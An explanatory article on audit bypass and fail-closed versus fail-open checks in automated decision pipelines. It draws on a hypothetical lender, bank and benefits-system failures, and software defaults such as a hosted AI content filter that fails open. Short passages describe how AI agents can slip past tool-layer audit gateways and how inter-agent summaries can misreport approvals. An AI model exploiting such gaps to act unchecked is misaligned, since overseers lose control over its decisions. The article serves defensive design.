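# Critical-audit bypass and fail-closed audit stages in AI decision pipelines

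## Automated decisions and the audit they must pass

An automated decision is a choice about a person or a transaction that software makes with little or no human involvement, such as whether to grant a loan, what to charge for insurance, whether to stop a benefit, or whether to send an order to an exchange. In regulated fields, many of these decisions have to pass a check before they take effect. A critical-audit bypass happens when a decision takes effect without passing that check. The term is descriptive and has no standard definition in law or engineering.

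A hypothetical consumer lender makes 10,000 automated decisions a day on loan applications. This volume is realistic. Upstart (2026), an American lending marketplace, reported 574,089 loans for the third quarter of 2026, or about 6,200 a day, and more than 90% of its loans go through with no human intervention by Upstart. These figures cover only loans granted, not applications refused.

### From application to letter

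The lender's decision pipeline is the chain of steps from an application to a decision that takes effect. It starts with input data, which consists of the applicant's answers on the form and a file from a credit bureau. A statistical model turns the data into a score, an estimate of how likely the applicant is to repay. Business rules turn the score into a decision. One rule sets the minimum score, and under others the lender refuses an applicant regardless of score, for example because of a recent bankruptcy.

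A model's score and the rules applied to it can each look reasonable and still produce a wrong decision together. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, describes a transaction with a fraud score of 0.72 that goes through because review begins at 0.75. If the transaction later proves fraudulent, an investigator needs a record of both numbers to work out whether the model scored it badly or somebody set the threshold badly for that type of transaction.

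Suppose the lender's rules produce a refusal. The software selects the reasons and drafts a letter, and the case enters the audit stage. The lender then checks whether the reasons in the letter are the ones that led to the refusal, and whether the credit policy behind the rules is the one now in force. The verdict can be pass, fail, or no usable answer (the check crashed, ran out of time or lacked data). If the verdict is a pass, the letter goes out and the decision takes effect. This step is called the release. The lender also stores an audit record of what it checked, which rules it checked against, the verdict, and when the check took place.

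Both checks are harder than they sound. US lenders must give refused applicants accurate reasons under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, ties accuracy to the pipeline step at which the application failed. If the score caused the refusal, the reasons must be factors in the score. If an automatic-refusal rule caused it, the lender must disclose the specific factor that triggered the rule. If the application passed the scoring step and a person then refused it, the reasons must be things that person reviewed. This check therefore requires data on which step produced the refusal, in addition to the letter.

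In its notes on the sample forms, the CFPB also does not allow a lender to tick the closest reason on the list when the real one is missing. For example, a lender that considers only bank references has to write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

Earnest Operations, a student-loan company, allegedly got this wrong. The allegations, which Earnest denied, are in the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a $2.5 million settlement that the state announced on July 10, 2025, according to DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025). Like the invented lender, Earnest used automatic "knockout rules", model scores and human underwriters. Employees who declined an application by hand picked the reasons from a drop-down menu, which at various times lacked factors that the models used, such as the rank of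 the applicant's school. When the true reason was missing, they picked another. Earnest also used a model to generate reasons. Sometimes it gave no specific reason, and the application went to an employee who could not see why the scoring model had declined it.

A check that compared each letter with the factors behind the refusal would have caught the menu problem quickly. It would not have helped the employee in the last case, who had no true reason against which to compare anything.

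The policy check can pass decisions based on an outdated policy. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes an identity-checking pipeline for a consumer credit product. The compliance team dropped an extra verification step for applicants above a certain credit score. While the new policy document awaited human sign-off, the software kept applying the old one and put customers through a step they no longer had to take. Internal audit found the problem, which the system's own monitoring had missed. Because the old document was still the latest *approved* version, a check for the latest approved version would have passed every one of those cases. Guda and colleagues suggest sending cases to a person whenever a newer version is awaiting approval.

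### Three things called audit

The lender's audit stage is a check inside the pipeline, before release. "Audit" can also mean the log of what happened, or a later examination by someone outside the pipeline.

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes an *audit trail* from an *audit*. An audit trail is a chronological record that lets someone reconstruct the events around a transaction from start to finish. An audit is an independent review of records and activities, which internal auditors or an outside party may carry out.

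Public finance has long had checks both before and after the fact. INTOSAI's *The Lima Declaration* (1977), a founding text of government auditing from the international organisation of state audit offices, calls them pre-audit and post-audit. INTOSAI argued that pre-audit can prevent damage but creates too much work and blurs responsibility, while post-audit shows who was accountable and may lead to compensation. Software has made the workload less of a problem, since the lender can run its check on every refusal. Responsibility is still blurred, because when a bad letter gets through, the credit team and whoever runs the audit stage can each blame the other.

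The log and the later examination both depend on the check before release, which is the subject here. Without that check, even an accurate log only records unchecked decisions. An examiner who arrives in March can redo a few dozen refusals by hand, but for the rest she has to rely on evidence that the check ran on each of them and worked. Letters that bypassed the check may also be missing from the records she samples.

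### Mandatory and critical

An audit stage is mandatory when law, a supervisor or the organisation's own policy requires every decision of a given class to pass it before release. The source of the requirement is often indirect. Regulation B requires lenders to give accurate reasons for a refusal, and Guda and colleagues note that the 2026 amendments left this duty unchanged. The regulation does not require a check before the refusal is mailed. The invented lender's management chose that check to meet the duty and wrote it into company policy, which makes the stage mandatory for every refusal.

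A written requirement does not guarantee that people will follow it. Earnest's policy was for its compliance officer to receive written certification that each new underwriting criterion complied with the company's fair-lending policy. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General, the officer never received one.

An audit stage is critical when a wrong decision does harm that is hard to undo after release, as with an executed trade or a payment that has left the bank. A lender's refusal letter is a less obvious case. The lender can send a correction, but by then an applicant who read the wrong reason may have spent months repairing the wrong part of her finances. The lender also has little reason to rush, since the CFPB allows 30 days from a complete application to notify the applicant.

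Whether a check is mandatory doesn't determine whether it is critical. *When Not to Automate* (2026), a protocol for deciding which tasks an organisation should leave to people, has separate fields for whether regulation requires a human in the loop and for the estimated cost of reversal in euros. A company may require a layout check for every approval letter, even though that check is hardly critical. It may also send large payments to new accounts without requiring anyone to look at them first, although a check there would be critical.

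An audit bypass is the release of a decision without a valid pass verdict on that same decision and without an authorised override. It is a critical-audit bypass when the audit stage is both mandatory and critical. In an override, a named person with authority releases a decision without a pass and records the release as an override, so a credit officer who signs for one letter has not bypassed the audit. The verdict must be on the same decision because software can change a letter after the check or attach a verdict to the wrong case. A pass is not valid if the check examined nothing. A check that did its work but reached the wrong answer is a bad audit rather than a bypass, and needs different repairs.

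The closest published term is probably Guda and colleagues' "gate bypass", which is narrower because it covers only events that the software logs under the wrong case or fails to log.

### What an audit stage is made of

The simplest stage is a set of fixed rules. The lender's software can compare the policy version on the case with the version in force, and each stated reason with the list of factors that counted against the applicant. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) applies such rules to credit scoring, using a public dataset of 1,000 German credit records. A compliance officer writes five controls with numerical thresholds, and software tests the data and the model against them. The data failed the age control because the ratio between age groups was 0.286 and had to be above 0.50. These controls test a model before it goes to market, while the lender needs to check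 each letter, but it can use rules of the same form. Fixed rules are cheap to run and give the same answer every time, but they are poor at judging meaning, such as whether a sentence in plain English fairly describes a factor in the score.

A second model can read that sentence. In *MASRubric* (2026), an auditing agent checks another agent's output against one criterion at a time. The overall result is then compared with a threshold to select one of three outcomes for the message. Whether the second model runs separately matters as much as how good it is. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) argues that AI systems that do research need a separate audit process, because audit instructions in the first model's own prompt leave it to judge its own work and have no effect once it has stopped. The argument applies just as well to a model that drafts refusal letters. A separate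 model can still be wrong, though, and two similar models may well miss the same errors.

A person can do the check instead. *CredWise* (2026), a framework for assessing credit risk, leaves the final lending decision to a human reviewer, who sees the model's estimate, how much each input contributed to it, the relevant passages of lending policy, and results from a database analysis. It presents these separately so the reviewer can tell model output from policy. High volume makes human review difficult. If half of the lender's 10,000 daily decisions are refusals and each takes three minutes to read carefully, reviewing them would require 250 hours a day, or more than thirty full-time reviewers.

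A mixture will therefore suit most large pipelines. Guda and colleagues report that about four in five of their identity cases went through automatically on the same day, and the rest went to human reviewers. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) describes a mixed stage for systems in which a language model answers from documents it has looked up. Each measurement is set to observe, review or block. A failure on a fixed critical list, which includes leaked personal data and mismatched document versions, blocks the case whatever the setting. A failure on a measurement set to "review" sends the case to a person. A case goes through if it has no failures that require blocking or review.

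One more outcome, "not evaluable", covers a case with no measurements. The gate tests for it first because such a case has no failed measurements and would otherwise pass as clean. Every audit stage must either hold a case when no verdict comes back (fail-closed) or release it (fail-open).

### When the decision happens in the middle

In the pipeline described so far, the check has an obvious place between the decision and the letter. Pipelines of AI agents may not have one. An agent here is a language model that plans its own steps and calls tools, such as software that fetches a credit file, looks up a policy or sends a message. As Guda and colleagues point out, conventional network security sends every consequential request through a gateway that can inspect and block it. An agent acts by calling a tool in the middle of its reasoning, with no built-in checkpoint between the model's choice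 and the tool's effect. If the lender gives an agent a tool for sending letters, the refusal takes effect whenever the agent calls that tool, perhaps with several steps still to go.

Decisions are harder still to audit when several agents make them together. Solozobov argues that such a decision is a product of the whole chain of delegation, so there is no single point to capture. He rated four designs by how many of six kinds of evidence about a decision, such as the logic and the thresholds, they produce just by running. Rule engines produce five, models combined with rules three, models with a human reviewer one, and multi-agent systems none. These are one researcher's judgments about architectures, not measurements of deployed systems, but it is hard to dispute that multi-agent systems rank last.

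Messages between agents are also an unreliable way to communicate an audit verdict. *EAIR* (2026), a study of agents in company workflows, includes a run in which an approver confirmed an 18% pricing exception directly to the account owner. Two steps later, a summary passed along by another route contained the outdated claim that nobody had approached the committee. The owner filed a second request, and the approver replied that it had already approved an identical one. This error only duplicated some work, but a summary reporting an approval that nobody gave would let an unaudited decision through.

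One response is to choose where to audit within a fixed budget, as *BRA-Audit* (2026) does. Before each round, a scheduler picks a share of the agents' steps as audit points, and an auditor reads everything that led up to each point since the previous one. This may be a sensible way to monitor a large system, but it cannot serve as a mandatory stage by itself, because a mandatory stage has to cover every refusal and a fixed budget leaves some out.

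Guda and colleagues instead rebuilt the missing gateway at the layer through which agents call their tools. In their reference design, each call has to pass checks on authorisation, data handling and policy before the tool runs. At the end, the software reconstructs the evidence for the whole case and saves the outcome only if that evidence is complete; otherwise the case goes to a person. The lender's agent would have to hold the letter until the case passes this final check, because the check can't stop a letter that has already been sent. The design also works only if agents can't reach the tools any other way. A script that calls a tool directly leaves no entry in the log, so the final check can find the evidence complete even though the case broke the rules. Guda and colleagues call this the dominant failure in practice.

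## What counts as bypassing an audit

An audit pass counts only if it covers the same content as the decision that takes effect, applies the rules in force and comes before release. A decision released without such a pass or an authorised override has bypassed its audit. This is true even if nobody intended the bypass, as with a software fault, and even if the decision was correct. For example, if a lender mails an accurate refusal letter without the check, the letter has still bypassed the audit.

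### The conditions one by one

Suppose the invented lender's audit stage crashes while checking a refusal, and the letter goes out anyway. Without a pass verdict, nobody knows whether the stated reasons were the real ones. Sending a letter after a failed audit is worse in one respect, because the lender had the audit result and ignored it. The applicant can't tell either letter from one that passed, and that is a large part of why bypasses last so long.

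An audit pass has to cover the content that was actually sent. Suppose the audit stage approves a letter that gives "insufficient bank references" as the reason, and a formatting step then replaces that reason with the nearest phrase from a standard list. The applicant gets an unchecked letter, while the audit record shows a pass with the right case number and a plausible time.

An audit must check a decision against the rules in force when the decision is released. If a credit refusal is checked against last month's policy, a pass establishes only that the refusal would have been proper last month. The identity-checking pipeline that Guda and colleagues described had a similar fault. A pass can also lapse if the rules change while the refusal letter waits in a queue.

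The timing of the audit also matters. If the lender checks Monday's letters on Monday night, it can still usefully find errors and send corrections, but it can't stop the wrong letters from going out.

Switching off the audit stage counts as a bypass, not an override. Suppose the stage fails and an engineer switches it off to clear a queue of 3,000 credit refusal letters. The lender then has 3,000 bypasses, even though she chose to release the letters and her name may be in the change log, because her permission to change software does not give her authority to refuse credit without a check.

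### How decisions get past the check

There are four main ways for this to happen:

- The pipeline never sends the decision to the audit stage, because the decision took another path or because somebody left its whole class out of scope.
- The stage gives no answer, and the pipeline treats the silence as a pass.
- The stage gives a verdict that does not bind, so a fail stops nothing.
- The stage runs on empty, partial or outdated material, and its pass refers to something other than this decision under today's rules.

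One incident can fall into several of these categories. Five documented control failures test the categories and the definition. All five involved automated controls, though not all used AI, and the faults were mostly in ordinary parts that AI pipelines also have, such as data feeds, lists and limits.

### Transactions that no check examined

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, intentionally excluded many types of transaction from its automated monitoring for money laundering, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* These included all domestic clearing-house transfers (the electronic payments used for wages and bills) and most cheques. From January 1, 2018 to April 12, 2024, 92% of the bank's transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored.

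The bank signed plea agreements in October 2024. The ABA Banking Journal (2024) listed a criminal penalty of $1.43 billion, a forfeiture of $452.4 million and a civil penalty of $1.3 billion. Fines from two banking supervisors counted towards these sums.

The Treasury bureau that imposed the civil penalty, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), gave an example of what slipped through. Between 2018 and 2023, according to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), the bank processed more than 3,000 transactions worth over $300 million for a Ponzi scheme. Nearly half of them involved cheques, which the bank was not properly monitoring. It began to report the activity only after an inquiry from law enforcement in 2021. (TD Bank admits the facts in its plea agreements and neither admits nor denies the rest of FinCEN's findings.)

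Federal regulators and TD Bank's internal auditors had both raised concerns about the bank's monitoring, according to ASIS International's *TD Bank Pled Guilty*, but the gap remained. FinCEN found that the responsible compliance officer knew of material gaps that stayed open for many years. US banks must also test their own compliance independently, but TD Bank's testing missed the gaps.

Metro Bank, a British bank, meant to monitor every transaction, but a time stamp error caused it to miss some. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) to the bank from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, a database supplied the monitoring software with separate records for customers, accounts and transactions. The software accepted a transaction only if it already held the matching account. New account records were stamped one day after the processing day, but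 the extraction code selected records stamped one day before it. If a customer opened an account and used it on the same day, the account record never arrived, and the software rejected every transaction on that account until something updated the record. It put the rejected transactions in "Bad Data" folders, which staff checked only occasionally.

This fault alone kept more than 46.5 million transactions on about 166,000 accounts out of the monitor. Between June 6, 2016 and December 17, 2020, Metro failed to monitor over 60 million transactions worth more than £51 billion, about 6% of its transactions. The FCA fined it £16,675,200. The bank found the time-stamp fault itself on April 17, 2019, almost three years after the software went live, while testing an upgrade to its core banking system. A coding error then left more than 1,400 customers out of the bank's review of the missed transactions,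 and a second review was needed to find them.

The law firm Hickman & Rose notes in *Metro Bank* that the FCA criticised automated monitoring at NatWest, HSBC, Santander and Metro within three years, and sees a recurring problem with the data fed into these systems.

Strictly, neither bank's failure was an audit bypass, because transaction monitoring usually examines payments that have already gone through and produces alerts for investigators, rather than an approval that the payment must wait for. Both are included because they show clearly how a check can miss a whole class of cases. TD Bank chose to leave transactions out, and Metro missed them because of a two-day mismatch between time stamps. Neither mechanism depends on when the check runs, so a lender's audit could likewise exclude refusals of existing customers or miss every application that arrives after midnight.

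Metro's case also shows how a missing result can be treated as a pass. The monitoring software rejected incomplete records, but the payments still went ahead. An account with no alerts therefore looked clean even if the software had rejected its transactions without examining them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes instead that a result of "Unable to Assess" put work on hold, as a failure would, until the auditors have met.

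### Warnings that a trader could click away

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup Global Markets in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the value, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) to the firm. This produced a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

The trader did check the size, but looked at only one field on the screen, which gave the basket's value. The software calculated this value by multiplying the number of units by the index price. The price feed was unavailable, so the software used −1 as the price, and the field read −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen had the correct total.

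A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the arm of the Bank of England that supervises large banks and investment firms, also investigated. According to its *Final Notice* (2024) to Citigroup, 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, which a trader could not override, and the rest were soft blocks, which a trader could override. One soft block had a $100 million limit on the basket's total value, but its message that morning was that the total "cannot be found" for lack of market data. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without scrolling down. A final confirmation box showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

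The hard blocks stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion. Further controls suspended most of the rest during trading, but Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares across European exchanges before the trader noticed an odd position in a risk system and cancelled the order, 14 minutes after placing it. Two monitoring teams had not raised the alarm. One did not act on 284 alerts, and the other's software filtered out nearly all of them. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trade. The FCA fined it £27,766,200 and the PRA £33,880,000.

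Citigroup's London desk had long lacked a hard block on the total value of a basket, which would have stopped every order. The New York desk had used one since May 2013, but London didn't get its own until May 13, 2022, eleven days after the trade.

The trader's click fits better as a verdict that did not bind than as an authorised override, even though the software let traders dismiss soft blocks. An override is a choice to release something known to have no pass. This trader did not know that anything was wrong and could dismiss more than 600 warnings unread. The trader was also the person whose typing errors the check was meant to catch. The PRA wrote that the alert "was by-passed".

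### The right check on the wrong material

Starling Bank, a British app-based bank, screened its customers against the Consolidated List, the UK government's list of people and organisations under financial sanctions. From July 20, 2017 to January 30, 2023, a wrong setting restricted the comparison to individuals on the list with UK citizenship or residency. They made up 39 of 3,088 entries, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) to Starling.

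Starling's own compliance and risk staff found the fault in a review that began in January 2023. They discovered that the software had produced no sanctions alerts for individual customers since July 1, 2022. After correcting the setting, the bank screened all 3.5 million active customers again and got about 48,000 alerts to review. At least one person under sanctions had opened an account. The FCA fined Starling £28,959,426 for this failure and for opening 54,359 accounts for higher-risk customers after the FCA had barred it from taking them on.

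Starling's screening was late as well as based on an incomplete list. The bank screened customers only after opening their accounts, and then once every 14 days, so it opened accounts without any verdict. Even if the bank had fixed the list, a person under sanctions could still have held an account for up to two weeks.

In Australia, the outdated material was the law. People there who receive unemployment payments have to meet "mutual obligations", such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. The Targeted Compliance Framework, a largely automated system, penalises those who do not, most heavily by cancelling their payment. Until April 2022, the law required the government to cancel payments after persistent failures without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so an official had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate in the person's circumstances.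 The explanatory notes to the bill mentioned someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

Nobody changed the software, and officials went on deciding whether the person had a reasonable excuse and entering the answer. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that if the answer was no, the system cancelled the payment automatically. Officials did not consider the new question, and the system had no step at which they could. The Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reported 985 unlawful cancellations, affecting 964 people, between April 8, 2022 and July 4, 2024. Another 45 people lost payments automatically after that date under a different section of the law, which brings the total to the 1,009 given in Information Age's *Not lawful: govt system cancelled 1,009 job seekers' benefits*.

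External lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising the employment department on another matter. The department then took almost ten months to pause the cancellations. The Ombudsman made recommendations and imposed no fine. By December 1, 2025, the government had repaid 604 people A$872,963.80, about A$1,445 each, which is roughly the four weeks of support a person loses after a cancellation.

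Of the five cases, this one fits "critical-audit bypass" most closely. The law required a step between the system's result and the cancellation, and that step did not take place. This is enough to meet the definition, although one could reasonably argue that weighing a person's circumstances is part of making the decision and not an audit of it. Losing a month's income is also hard to undo for someone living below the poverty line.

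Quality control did not catch it either. Services Australia, the agency that pays the benefits, checked whether its decisions had support in legislation and policy, but it assumed that the automation already matched the law. The Ombudsman thought such checks were unlikely to have found the fault. A second check is of little use if it relies on the same outdated assumption as the first.

### Why the gaps lasted

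The Citigroup trader could watch the position grow minute by minute. In the other four cases, an unchecked decision looked the same as one that had passed, and the gaps lasted from just over two years to more than six.

Even so, in every case somebody knew about at least part of the problem early on, as TD Bank's compliance officer did. Metro employees tried to escalate the rejected records in 2017 and 2018. A committee agreed in January 2018 to review them, but removed the decision from its final minutes and did not discuss the matter again until April 2019. The FCA wrote to Starling in March 2021 that the bank was in practice screening only against people known to live in or have links to the UK, which sounds very much like the fault Starling identified 22 months later. When Services Australia saw the draft law, it called it "critically important" to discuss the removal of "must", but then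 accepted the department's assurance that existing processes would stay the same. The PRA had repeatedly criticised Citigroup's trading controls since 2018, as had the firm's own risk and compliance staff.

Part of the trouble at Metro was that, until December 2020, nobody could tell how many customer transactions the software was rejecting, because the "Bad Data" folders also held internal transactions that needed no monitoring. That month, the bank began a daily comparison of the records sent with those the software had received or rejected. A mismatch now triggers an email to the financial crime team. The FCA considered that the bank should have made this comparison from the first day, and that it could have exposed the time-stamp fault sooner.

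### Audit errors, overrides and samples

Citigroup's bad trade also included an audit that ran and was wrong. Each of the 291 orders that left the trader's screen had passed a hard limit of $2 billion per order. The check ran on the right order, before release, and its verdict was binding, but the limit was too high. The average order was worth about $670 million, and Citigroup cut the limit to $250 million three days later. Another control, which suspended trading in a share after its price had moved by 15%, was also set too high. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% at the start of the pandemic and had not reviewed it since.

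An audit error calls for a better check, such as a lower limit, a more accurate model or a more careful reviewer. A bypass calls for repairs to the pipeline around the check, and improving the check itself does little good. Some simple arithmetic shows the difference. If a share *w* of all letters is wrong, a share *b* bypasses the audit, and the audit misses a share *m* of the wrong letters it examines, then the share of letters that go out wrong is

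*w* × (*b* + (1 − *b*) × *m*).

Suppose the lender drafts 5,000 refusals a day, of which 4% (200) are wrong. If 5% of letters bypass the audit and it misses 2% of the wrong ones it examines, about 14 wrong letters go out each day, 10 of which bypassed the audit. Halving the miss rate would prevent about two wrong letters a day, while halving the bypass rate would prevent about five. The lender's own figures would probably lead it to work on the miss rate instead, because it can measure that rate only on letters the audit examined.

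The calculation assumes that letters that bypass the audit are wrong as often as the rest, but they may be wrong more often. At Metro, the unmonitored transactions were not a random sample, because about three quarters of them came from accounts that customers had used on the day they opened them.

This is also what separates a gap from a lawful sample. The lender's policy might require staff to reread one approval letter in 50. The other 49 bypass nothing, because the requirement never covered them. Whoever has authority over the requirement chose the sample, and every letter has a known chance of selection. At TD Bank, domestic clearing-house transfers had no chance of selection for years, and the bank added no new monitoring scenarios from 2014 through 2022 despite known deficiencies. That is a gap, even though US rules allow banks to base customer monitoring on risk. If the rule requires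 a check on every decision, any decision left out of the sample bypasses the audit.

Overrides should be counted separately from bypasses. If a credit officer properly overrides the audit stage for 300 letters a day, none of those overrides is a bypass, but the lender should still find out whether the stage is too strict or the officer is signing without reading.

### A check that can never fail

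Suppose the lender's reason check is meant to compare each letter with the factors behind the refusal, but a bug makes it take those factors from the letter too, so it compares the text with itself and always finds a match. The check still runs on every refusal before release, with the current policy loaded, and leaves a tidy record each time. Is this a bypass or just a very bad audit?

The case for calling it an audit error is that the stage ran on the right letter and returned a verdict. If poor quality alone can turn an audit into a bypass, a check that catches one error in ten might also count as a bypass, and the term would then mean little more than that someone disapproves of the audit.

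Bayes' rule offers a way to tell a valid pass from a bypass. A pass multiplies the odds that a letter is wrong by the chance that a wrong letter passes, divided by the chance that a right letter passes. If a good check passes 2% of wrong letters and 99% of right ones, a pass lowers the odds about fiftyfold. If a weak check stops 10% of wrong letters and no right ones, a pass lowers the odds by 10%. The check that compares a letter with itself passes every letter, so the odds don't change, and the lender knows no more about the letter than if the stage had been switched off. Such a pass is not valid, and every letter released on it is a bypass.

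People who audit AI benchmarks have found the same fault. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a "silent no-op", in which an audit runs but its change to a test never reaches the figure being measured. The published numbers look normal, so someone who reads only the report cannot detect the failure.

Starling's screening is a harder case because it could fail. It could have matched a customer with any of 39 people, but not with any of the other 3,049 entries, so it makes sense to apply the test to each part of a requirement separately. Taken too far, that would count every missed match as a bypass. A part is bypassed only if the material the requirement calls for never reached the check. Leaving a name out of the comparison is therefore a bypass, while overlooking a variant spelling of a name that was included is an audit error. Some cases will stay unclear, such as a risk threshold so high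 that no realistic decision would cross it.

A long run without a fail is a warning sign. If one refusal letter in 1,000 is wrong and the check catches every wrong one, the chance of a day with 5,000 refusals and no fails is 0.999 to the power of 5,000, or about 0.7%. Starling's screening produced no alerts on individual customers for seven months, and the corrected software then flagged roughly one for every 73 customers. The bank had no regular reports on alert numbers, so nobody noticed the lack of alerts until the review. A run of passes can also mean that the letters are good. The lender can check whether the stage is working by giving it a letter with a deliberate mistake.

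## Fail-closed and fail-open: what happens when the audit gives no answer

An audit stage can catch every deliberate mistake and still sometimes give no usable answer. The pipeline then needs a rule for the letter that is waiting. A fail-closed pipeline releases a decision if the verdict is a pass. A fail-open pipeline releases it unless the verdict is a fail. These sound like two ways of putting the same thing, and for clear answers they are:

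| Verdict | Fail-closed: release if pass | Fail-open: release unless fail |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Release | Release |
| Fail | Hold | Hold |
| Error (the check crashed) | Hold | Release |
| Timeout (no answer in the time allowed) | Hold | Release |
| Incomplete (some parts went unchecked) | Hold | Release |
| Absent (no verdict ever arrived) | Hold | Release |

If someone tests the invented lender's audit stage with good letters and bad ones, the results will be the same under both rules. The difference appears only when the stage is in trouble. If the audit is mandatory, every letter that a fail-open pipeline sends out without an answer is an audit bypass. (Neither rule helps with a letter that leaves by a route where no software asks for a verdict, which is a problem of complete mediation.)

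### One condition apart

In code, the two rules differ by one condition. This is fail-closed:

```
verdict = audit(letter)
if verdict == PASS:
    release(letter)
else:
    hold(letter)
```

And this is fail-open:

```
verdict = audit(letter)
if verdict == FAIL:
    hold(letter)
else:
    release(letter)
```

A programmer could easily write the second version without noticing there was a choice, because "stop the bad letters" is a natural way to describe an audit's purpose.

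Error handling can also turn a strict-looking rule into a lax one. In the next version, the audit returns a list of problems:

```
problems = []
try:
    problems = audit(letter)
except AuditError:
    log("audit unavailable")
if problems is empty:
    release(letter)
```

When the audit crashes, it raises an exception, a signal that interrupts the program. The `except` line catches the signal, writes a note in the log and lets the program carry on. Programmers call this swallowing the exception, and often do it with good reason, since a fault in a minor part shouldn't bring down everything else. But here the list stays empty, as it started. An empty list can therefore mean either that the audit found nothing wrong or that it crashed, and the letter goes out in both cases.

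The fix is to start the audit from "no verdict" instead of an empty list and to make it return an explicit pass. To fail closed, a stage that combines several checks must require every check to pass. Requiring only that no check failed is fail-open, because a check that crashed has not returned a failure.

### A principle from 1975

The idea behind fail-closed design appears in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a founding paper of computer security by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. They called it "fail-safe defaults", meaning that a system should deny access unless a rule permits it, and credited E. Glaser with suggesting it in 1965.

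They gave two reasons. First, designers of a large system will overlook some cases, and the default determines what happens in them. Second, people notice a rule that wrongly denies access sooner than one that wrongly grants it, because the person kept out complains, while wrongly granted access may prompt no complaint.

Both reasons apply to the lender, but refusing a loan is itself a decision that takes effect and needs its own audit. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote about access to stored information, where refusing to open a file has no further effect. If the audit stage times out on an approval and the software rejects the application as a precaution, the lender has released an unaudited refusal. To fail closed, the lender has to withhold any decision until the audit returns a verdict.

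### What deployed software does

Vault, a HashiCorp program that stores passwords and encryption keys and supplies them to other software, has an unusually strict audit rule. It records requests and responses on one or more "audit devices", such as a file or a connection to a log server, and does not respond if no device can record the request. HashiCorp's *Audit devices*, from the documentation for version 1.15, explains that "ignoring auditing failures opens an avenue for attack". Vault follows the same principle as a fail-closed audit stage, although it requires a log entry rather than a verdict on the content.

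Because of this strictness, a full disk is enough to stop Vault, as HashiCorp's *Recover blocked audit devices* explains. An administrator can't then solve the problem by adding another audit device, because Vault can't process that request either. A second device set up in advance helps if the first returns an error, since one successful write is enough, but not if the first hangs, because every request then waits for a write that never finishes. Vault can also block when a single log entry is too large for the system log, for example after someone lists a very large number of certificates.

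Even Vault's fail-closed rule has exceptions. In version 1.15, sixteen kinds of request never go through the audit system, including health checks and the command that unlocks Vault after a restart. A new server also has no audit device until an administrator enables one.

Other products let the operator choose. Kubernetes, which runs software across many servers, can send a proposed change to an outside service, called an admission webhook, for approval before the change takes effect. If the service returns an error or takes too long (ten seconds by default), the `failurePolicy` setting determines whether Kubernetes rejects the change (`Fail`) or allows it (`Ignore`). The default is `Fail` in the current version of the interface but was `Ignore` in the earlier beta version.

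SQL Server, Microsoft's database, has three settings for what to do when it can't write to its audit log. `SHUTDOWN` stops the whole server, `FAIL_OPERATION` stops only the actions that the audit covers, and `CONTINUE` carries on without the records. The default is `CONTINUE`, so the database fails open unless an administrator changes the setting. `FAIL_OPERATION` is closest to what the lender needs, because one unanswered case shouldn't stop the other 9,999.

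Microsoft's hosted AI models fail open too. Their content filter runs each prompt and answer through classifiers that look for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. According to the April 2026 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or too slow, "your request still completes without content filtering". The reply carries status code 200, the standard web code for success, as a filtered reply does. The only sign that filtering failed is an error object in the reply with the message "The contents are not filtered", which Microsoft advises developers to check for. Microsoft's *Content filtering* already described this behaviour in October 2024.

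Failing open is probably a sensible default for a chatbot that suggests recipes. A company that treats the filter as a mandatory check has to add the fail-closed behavior itself. Checking for the error object helps, but any answer without one is still released. It is safer to hold every answer that lacks an explicit result for each category. The service has returned these results with ordinary replies since the API versions of early 2024.

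A pipeline can also continue after an incomplete audit without treating the result as approved. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) presents software that generates robot control programs from a logical description of the task. An auditor then explores every state the program can reach, looking for dead ends and for loops from which the robot can never finish its task. In one simulated delivery task, it found a loop in which the controller kept placing items and never moved the robot again. A confirmed defect stops the pipeline. If the auditor runs out of time, the pipeline still produces a program for inspection or testing, but marks its audit as incomplete. Conner and colleagues write that this continuation "is not audit certification", and that deployment policy should reject such a program unless a designer explicitly accepts it.

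Their auditor shows why an incomplete audit should never count as a pass. It can report a defect as soon as it finds one, but it can give a clean verdict only after it has explored every reachable state. Similarly, if a lender's audit stage has checked only three of the four reasons in a refusal letter, it can fail the letter for a defect in one of those three, but it cannot pass the letter until it has checked the fourth.

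The design's weakness is that the software has no setting to block a program with an incomplete audit, so it relies on the people who deploy the program to read the mark. The case studies did not test this weakness because every audit finished in time, the slowest in 75.4 milliseconds.

### Ten unaudited decisions a day

Suppose the lender sends all 10,000 of its daily decisions, including approvals, to the audit stage, and the stage gives no verdict on 0.1% of them. If the pipeline fails open, it releases 10 unaudited decisions a day, or 3,650 a year. If the stage also goes down for four hours, and applications arrive evenly around the clock, the pipeline releases about 1,667 more unaudited decisions, roughly as many as it would in five and a half months without an outage.

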